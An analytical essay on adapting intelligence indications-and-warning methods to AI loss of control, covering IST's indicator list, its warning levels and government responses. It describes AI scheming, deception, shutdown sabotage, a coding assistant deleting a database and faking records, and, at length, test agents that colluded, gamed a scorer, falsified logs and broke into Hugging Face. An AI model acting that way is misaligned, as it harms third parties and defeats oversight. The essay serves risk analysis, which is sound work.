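With loss of control, the danger comes from the AI system itself, so an analyst who wants to use indications and warning has to treat that system as the adversary. Cold War analysts never had to consider whether a missile might act against the people who built it. The fullest published attempt so far is *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. It lists behaviors that might show a system slipping out of its operators' control and proposes a scale of warning levels.

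### How IST built its list

The authors relied mainly on four closed meetings between April and October 2025, with participants from frontier companies, safety research groups, universities and policy organizations. They also interviewed researchers and engineers and drew on two tabletop exercises in which loss of control was part of a simulated crisis. Cold War compilers could study past wars and the enemy's doctrine, but IST had no past case to study, so its list rests on what experts expect to precede a loss of control. The authors acknowledge that there is no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for loss of control.

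They borrowed their terms partly from cybersecurity. In 2019, NATO's cyber defense center published a paper by Bilyana Lilly and colleagues that adapted indications and warning to cyber incidents. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the paper applied the Cold War distinction between indicators and indications to hackers. This changed the method fairly little, because a hacker still chooses to attack and often has to prepare.

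IST made a larger change. The American military dictionary defines an indication as information that bears "on the intention of a potential enemy," but IST's definitions mention neither an intention nor an enemy. It defines indicators as behaviors that "could signal progression toward a Loss of Control event," and indications as documented cases of those behaviors, in real use or in the laboratory.

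| Indicator | Meaning | Example from the IST report |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a goal covertly while appearing to comply | In a test, Claude 3 Opus overwrote new instructions to keep its existing goals |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to target the 2 percent of users who were susceptible and behaved properly with the rest |
| Deception | Giving people false beliefs | GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots |
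| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond what the operator allows | No case carries this label |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing the wrong goal | A game-playing agent ran to the end of the level, where the coins had been in training, and ignored coins placed elsewhere |
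| Model and behavior drift | Gradually losing safe behavior after release | Research on how ChatGPT's behavior changed over time |

The authors write that all seven have already occurred. The evidence is thinnest for unauthorized resource acquisition because they assign none of their eleven cases to it, although GPT-4's recruitment of a human worker would fit their definition.

### When every indicator is already present

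An indicator that has already appeared many times gives little further warning. Suppose evaluators find deception in some leading model in 99 percent of the years that lead to a loss of control and in 95 percent of the years that do not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so finding deception again would barely change a 2 percent estimate of the chance of a loss of control.

The first observation can be worth much more than later ones. IST found that many policymakers knew little about loss of control, and that people often thought of it as science fiction. Documented cases should persuade such readers that the behaviors are possible. Frank Denny similarly thought analysts had to find an attack conceivable before they could recognize the preparations. Once readers accept that the behaviors are possible, the list can't persuade them of it again.

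The eleven cases also involve many different systems, including GPT-4, o3, several Claude models and a simple game-playing agent, so together they don't show that any one system is getting closer to escaping control. Similarly, an analyst who combined a Soviet call-up with Chinese troop trains would have had two indications but no evidence that either country had taken both steps.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. That may be right, but their list gives no way to tell whether the probability is 5 percent or 0.5 percent.

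### Levels 0 to 5

The warning scale partly addresses this objection, because it accounts for where the behaviors occur, how often, and with what effect. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. At level 1, the behaviors have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 requires isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator. Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system. Level 4 combines widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work, and people are suffering harm at scale.

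IST's levels mostly describe what has already happened. IST modeled them on Britain's terrorism threat level, which states how likely an attack is, but its own scale is closer to a measure of how serious an incident was. IST concedes that companies may already have deployed dangerous systems widely by level 4, so a government that wanted strategic warning would need to act at level 2 or 3.

The authors take no formal position on which level the world had reached in February 2026, because they consider the question outside the scope of their research. Their evidence includes incidents in real use, which rules out levels 0 and 1.

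One of those incidents shows how hard it is to choose between the higher levels. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. As an isolated incident, this belongs at level 2. But the authors find deception, self-preservation and scheming in it, and it also involved concealment and harm, so it meets every condition in the main description of level 4 except the requirement that such incidents be widespread. The authors separate these conditions with semicolons and follow them with "and/or," so it is unclear whether a case has to meet them all.

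### What happened at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder test of the scale. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

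ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such exercises began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check those records, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers.

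OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

This was a very strong indication of loss of control, and it involved the indicator for which IST had the least evidence. It was not a complete loss of control in the sense used here, because there is no evidence that OpenAI would have been unable to stop the agents if it had known what they were doing.

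### Level 1 or level 4

The intrusion does not fit level 1, because a level 1 incident has to stay inside a controlled evaluation and these agents broke into another company's live systems. A company that wanted to classify it at level 1 could still point out that the agents were taking part in an evaluation, that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and that the main model was a research prototype.

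The case for level 4 is stronger. The agents used credentials without permission, which is unauthorized resource acquisition. They also covertly pursued a forbidden goal and tried to deceive the scorer, which fit IST's descriptions of scheming and deception.

The evidence of concealment is mixed. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions, and those actions were all small-scale tests. Where agents explained why they wanted to falsify records, they always aimed to fool the automated scorer, never people. However, one agent gave an innocent-sounding description to a malicious change it proposed to Hugging Face's code, which could have misled reviewers.

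It is debatable whether such incidents were "widespread," but IST also allows level 4 when systems can operate autonomously outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms, and the agents did both. A literal reader could even argue for level 5, which includes autonomous pursuit of misaligned objectives with "cascading effects across interconnected systems." This seems too high, because Hugging Face locked the agents out. Still, the scale needs clearer rules, because people can defend anything from level 1 to level 5 for the same incident.

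The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) test runs in late July raise the same problem. METR cites an AISI report on unsanctioned behavior by agents during cyber testing, and notes that other companies' agents had also set up improvised message boards. By setting alone, these runs belong at level 1. To place the runs higher, an official would need to show that the agents had affected real systems, and would also have to consider whether the agents had concealed their actions or caused harm. The test setting does not answer these questions.

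It would help to record these facts separately and choose the level later, because two officials could agree on the facts and still disagree about the level. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control, which at least separates how far control has failed from how often researchers have seen warning behaviors. An incident form for the Hugging Face case could state that the agents came from a test, reached an outside company's live systems, falsified some records, and lost access when the victim intervened.

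### Whether a model has intentions

The military definition raises a more basic problem because it depends on what an enemy intends. METR describes agents that "hoped," "believed" and "wanted" things, and the incident is difficult to describe without such words.

In a practical sense, the agents did have intentions. They wrote down goals, divided up the work and changed their methods when something failed. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. An analyst could have predicted much of their behavior by assuming they wanted to fool the scorer, without deciding whether a model has any inner experience. METR could also read the agents' written reasoning, which is more than American analysts had for Soviet leaders in 1968, although a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually influenced its actions.

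However, the agents do not seem to have been hostile to Hugging Face, so an analyst looking for signs of hostility would probably have found none. METR reports that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers.

The agents also made no decision long in advance that an analyst could have detected. An agent first asked the others for Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 9 July. Another found some the next day, and by early on 11 July the agents were extracting data from Hugging Face's servers. An analyst who detected the intention as soon as it appeared would have had less than two days' warning. In 1968, by contrast, most of the Soviet combat units were in position almost three weeks before they invaded Czechoslovakia.

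The agents' disposition, their tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, was visible much earlier. Since May, OpenAI's agents had been looking for ways around their restrictions when given impossible tasks. A disposition can partly replace the hostile decision in Grabo's method, because it gives separate incidents a common cause and analysts a reason to expect more of them. Evaluators can also test for a disposition by recreating the conditions.

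But while an army builds up before it attacks, a model's tendency to break rules might stay constant for months and do no harm until an agent gets a difficult task, a large budget and a way out of its test environment. Analysts therefore need to watch what agents have access to as well as how they behave. Stix and colleagues similarly concentrate on "extrinsic" factors, those outside the model itself.

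IST therefore reasonably leaves intention out of its definitions. This lets its list cover both accidents and deliberate rule-breaking, but the two require different evidence. IST counts insecure code from AI coding assistants as goal misgeneralization. Such code can be dangerous, but it does not suggest that the assistant will resist correction, whereas sabotaging a shutdown mechanism does.

It is less clear where the agents' disposition came from. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents could use an earlier unauthorized message board, so the model may have learned some of this behavior in training. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies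 in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected them.

### Counting incidents and judging their severity

A defender of IST's approach can reply that the presence of an indicator was never meant to be enough for a warning. Even if every model sometimes deceives people, a sharp rise in how often it happens or how much damage it does would still be informative. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to become normal as companies adopt autonomous agents. If he is right, analysts will need to know the usual rate of incidents to recognize an unusual one.

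OpenAI's own chronology is good evidence for this reply. Grabo would have recognized the pattern:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried and failed to reach the internet during an impossible task | Recorded no response |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another | Recorded no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity at about this time |
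| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software service and probed the research network | Investigated an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline and fixed the known flaw |
| 7–8 July | Found another way to communicate and reach the internet | Had approved the restart of testing on 7 July |
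| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Did not detect the attack until 19–20 July |

A checklist would have shown unauthorized resource acquisition in May and added little after that. Someone tracking severity would have seen the agents progress from a failed attempt to administrator control in seven weeks. The first notes between agents appeared 60 days before the break-in, and the June alert came 14 days before it. OpenAI could have stopped the tests or isolated the agents more thoroughly in either period.

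This is easier to see in hindsight, because OpenAI reconstructed parts of the chronology after the attack and the table omits the other alerts its staff had to deal with. But staff saw some of the most serious signs at the time, and the company admits that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn of the message board's significance, so part of the failure was the familiar problem of getting a warning to the people who could act on it.

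How often a behavior occurs can be much stronger evidence than whether it occurs at all. Suppose the rate at which agents break into outside systems, per million tasks, rises fivefold within three months in 40 percent of the periods that lead to a loss of control and in 5 percent of those that do not. Such a rise would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and would raise the estimated probability of a loss of control from 2 percent to about 14 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well until there are more serious incidents to study.

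The share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face depends on which agents are counted. More than 90 percent of those that had been active on the message board for several hours joined. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in all, the roughly 700 attackers were less than 4 percent of them. The first figure measures how readily agents joined once they were in contact with others, and the second is a better guide to how often agents in a test like this one become attackers.

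Incident counts also rise when people search harder. OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations of incidents after it began reviewing its old records, but this does not mean that its agents had become more dangerous. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. If companies used the same definitions and searched equally hard each month, analysts could compare counts from one period to the next.

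A company would also have to keep separate counts for each model. In the test that OpenAI designed after the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked forbidden infrastructure, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Averaging the two would misrepresent both, and Sol's record would not have predicted Astra's well. The company therefore has to start a new baseline whenever it trains a new model. Until it has that baseline, severity is a better guide than frequency.

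## What a warning about AI would let governments do

Grabo's rule that a warning does not exist until a policymaker has received and understood it applies to AI unchanged. A government could find the right evidence inside a company, judge it correctly, and still gain nothing because the judgment came too late for anyone to act. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) divides a successful warning into accurate and timely analysis, communication that reaches the right people, and leaders who are willing to respond. Each can succeed to some degree while the others fail.

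### How much time is left

An indicator's lead is the interval between the first evidence and the event. Collecting the evidence, analyzing it and persuading leaders all use up part of that lead:

warning time = lead − (collection + analysis + persuasion)

A warning comes early enough if it leaves more time before the event than the response takes. By this measure, Israel's warning in October 1973 came about two days too late.

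For AI, the calculation works best when a closed model already has a dangerous ability and governments are preparing for the release of an open-weight model that matches it. The lead is then how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, measured in time.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus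 4.6.

Four to seven months is about 122 to 213 days. If a company took 84 days to disclose a new ability, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach, defenders would have roughly 40 to 130 days left. If officials then spent 30 days checking the evidence and agreeing on a response, about 10 to 100 days would remain. An organization that needed 60 days to secure its systems might finish anywhere from more than a month early to about 50 days late.

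AISI counts the lag from the closed model's release, so any notice before release adds to the lead. OpenAI gave 27 days' notice that Astra might be Critical, which would extend the lead to between 149 and 240 days.

Specific warnings can take much longer. AISI announced its Zero Energy result on 1 December, 89 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, one should be able to break into the same network between early January and early April 2027, 33 to 123 days after the announcement. Cost is unlikely to deter many attackers, since Help Net Security reports a median of $429 per successful run for Astra and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

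### How reliable the lag is

AISI cautions that its July figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an early test of this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack called "The Last Ones," compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

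However, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and, as TechInformed reports, later published its weights. By this measure, the lag was only about three months.

The difference matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. The attacker's odds would probably be worse against a real network, because failed attempts might alert defenders, which the simulation didn't have. Still, a government has to decide whether it is preparing for an attack that works reliably or one that works occasionally, since the occasional kind will arrive sooner.

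Other estimates do not settle how quickly the gap is closing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index on which the newer GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models. The Geek's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes tests by the company Vals in which a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of hacking tasks and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81 percent. These scores are close, but they do not show how many months apart the models are. Defenders should probably plan for the short end of the range, because preparing a few months early has little downside for them.

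Governments may also be able to lengthen the lag between frontier models and their followers. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. If distillation is an important reason followers keep up, limiting who can use a closed model would slow the spread of its abilities as well as their immediate misuse.

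### Responses short of an emergency

A government that expected a military attack could put its forces on alert, reinforce a threatened border or mobilize its own army. Because these steps differ in cost, leaders could begin with a cheap one while the evidence was weak. Governments can also respond to AI by degrees:

| Response | How quickly it can work | What it leaves exposed | Cost if the alarm is false |
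|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | Days, or months if evaluators need a new test | Everything, until someone acts on the results | Staff time and computing |
| Patching and hardening | Hours for one flaw, months for a large organization | Old systems that nobody can patch | Low, since most of the work is useful anyway |
| Restricting access to a model | The same day, if the government has the legal power | Models whose weights are already public | High for the developer and its customers |
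| Pausing development | The same day, if the developer agrees | Models that already exist, and developers who refuse | Highest, especially if the pause is long |

Patching is the closest equivalent to reinforcing a border, because it protects against any attacker. It is also less provocative, since a hospital that updates its servers threatens nobody. But governments do not own most of the systems that need patching. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that every business that uses software harden its defenses, ideally within a few months. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now wants organizations to address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take offline any systems they cannot patch. An organization that depends on a system it cannot patch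 could need longer to replace it than open models take to catch up with closed ones.

Testing is a sensible first response to an ambiguous warning because it can make the next warning clearer. After the attack on Hugging Face, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, called for expanding CAISI's capacity to evaluate emerging risks. It also called for more alignment work, better risk management inside companies, and more information sharing.

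Restrictions and pauses act on the developer instead of strengthening the defender. They are the only responses in the table that can keep a dangerous ability from spreading, but a government can impose them only on developers within its reach.

### What governments did in 2026

On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. The agencies urged organizations to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse their response to a breach.

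The statement was good strategic warning in one respect, because the agencies addressed it to people who could act and told them what to do. If open-weight models would match April's closed models after four to seven months, the statement came about six weeks to five months before that happened. It was less specific than Grabo would have wanted, because it gave no probability and named no ability that attackers would soon have. The agencies acknowledged that the recommended actions were not new, so the warning was useful only if it made organizations carry them out sooner.

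The United States also began to review models before release. In *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*, Easterly (2026) recounts that President Donald Trump canceled the signing of one order on such reviews hours beforehand because he worried it would hold back companies. He later signed a similar order with a shorter review period. Rep. Lieu's office reports that, according to a White House official, agencies finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline, but its text was not public.

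Ten days after that order, on 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

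According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code that exploited a vulnerability. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the demonstration could not show whether the safeguard bypass was serious or minor.

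This account comes from a company with a product to defend, and officials may have known more. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not give details of its security concern. The later official explanation was also vague. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

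The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new automated filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models. So the restriction had some benefits even if the alarm was false. It also hurt security, because organizations using Mythos 5 for defense lost it for at least two weeks, although they could still use Anthropic's older models.

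In Ikani's terms, the leaders were highly receptive but the analysis was open to doubt, the reverse of Korea in November 1950. The episode also shows that restricting a model is more disruptive after release. Restricting it earlier delays a product, whereas Anthropic says Fable was already available to hundreds of millions of people. The government took the less disruptive course with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, asking the company to limit the initial rollout to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

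In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Timothy Frudd of The Epoch Times reports that its first meeting produced a plan to carry out a voluntary safety accord with technology companies. The force also set up committees, arranged regular reports on AI's effects on workers and the economy, and asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks. These could all be useful, but none is a system for regular warning.

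Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that AI had reached a "tipping point," according to The Jakarta Post. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 and said he hoped for a global agreement.

### Easterly's weekly council

The proposal closest to the old Watch Committee comes from Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025. Her August article, published in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), calls for a federal AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the frontier companies and senior intelligence and security officials would together examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models.

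Each meeting would produce a classified assessment setting out the most plausible dangers, the evidence for and against them, what the council did not know, and what to do. It would go to one senior White House official who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly believes the government could do this without a new agency or law.

Making one official responsible is better than having a committee that only reports. Weekly meetings could also save time. A council could have heard about the Medicare breach within a week of OpenAI's security team recording it, though American officials would still have had to tell Australia.

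The council would have been less certain to stop the attack on Hugging Face. It would have met about twice between the alert in late June and the break-in on 11 July. But the warning signs had not reached the right people even inside OpenAI, so the company's representative might have had nothing to report.

Secrecy could also keep the council's warnings from the people who need them. Copple describes how the US Navy, under orders to protect its sources, did not share its war warning with Army intelligence in Hawaii before Pearl Harbor. A water company that has to patch its systems is even less likely to see a classified assessment, so the council would need to issue public instructions too.

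### False alarms

Easterly wants the council to ask for the "most dangerous plausible story" that the evidence might support. This is a good way to find possibilities that others have missed, but it will produce more false alarms than asking what is probable. Her historical examples include the September 11 attacks, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. All of them were disasters, so they cannot show how often similar signs were not followed by one. She does accept that not every warning justifies drastic action.

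Suppose a real emergency is approaching in 1 percent of weeks, and the council raises an alarm in 80 percent of those weeks and 5 percent of the others. Over ten years it would raise about 4 true alarms and 26 false ones, so roughly one alarm in seven would be real.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on the response. If one alarm in seven is real, a response is worth making when it would prevent more than about seven times as much harm in a real emergency as it causes each time it is used. A few days of extra testing would often meet this standard, but recalling a widely used model might not. The council should therefore make a separate recommendation for each level of confidence, instead of choosing between doing nothing and declaring an emergency.

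Frequent false alarms would also make officials less willing to act, as the expensive mobilization of May 1973 may have done in Israel. If Anthropic is right about Fable, the next order to withdraw a model will meet more resistance, even if the evidence for it is much better.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If the Five Eyes statement led many organizations to patch their systems and few attacks followed, critics could say the agencies had exaggerated. Analysts could compare organizations that patched with those that did not, but those that patched probably differ in other ways too.

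AI analysts can partly avoid this problem by separating forecasts of what models can do from forecasts of harm. For example, they could predict that by a certain month an open-weight model will complete "The Last Ones" in at least half its attempts. Evaluators can check that prediction even if organizations have patched their systems. Cold War analysts could not test the claim that an attack would have come if nobody had prepared for it.

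A warning can also discourage companies from sharing the information needed for the next one. The report by Amazon's researchers led to the suspension of Anthropic's best models, so a company that finds a similar flaw in its own model now has a reason to keep quiet. Easterly points out that rival companies shared information about threats and planned their defenses together in CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. That is some evidence that competitors will talk to the government, but her council would also need them to report their own failures. They would probably be more candid if the usual first response to a report were more testing, and if the law required them to report serious incidents.

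### Warning and the race with rivals

News that foreign developers are catching up can be a reason to strengthen defenses or to build more powerful models faster. American officials have drawn both conclusions. Clayton told CNBC in October that the government was hardening critical systems and that the United States had to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In June, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the country must move quickly because its rivals were pushing ahead with AI, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. The supposed missile gap of the Cold War likewise helped justify new American weapons programs.

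Racing could spread dangerous abilities sooner and leave defenders less time to prepare. Suppose open-weight models trail American ones by six months. An ability that American companies reach in June will be available to everyone in December. If the companies speed up and reach it in March, everyone will have it in September. Defenders still have six months after the companies reach it, but they lose three months of earlier preparation.

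This argument assumes that followers depend on the leaders, either by distilling their models or by copying their published methods. If a rival would reach the same ability independently, slowing down would give up the lead without delaying the danger. Faster progress might also give defenders better tools. Analysts who warn about a rival's progress should estimate how much of it depends on American models, because the case for racing is much weaker if most of it does.

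The response to a warning would also depend on which official received it. Clayton has called winning the superintelligence race a national security "prerogative." If Easterly's assessments went to him, he would have an obvious reason to act on warnings about Chinese models, but it might be harder to persuade him to act on a warning that an American company should slow down.
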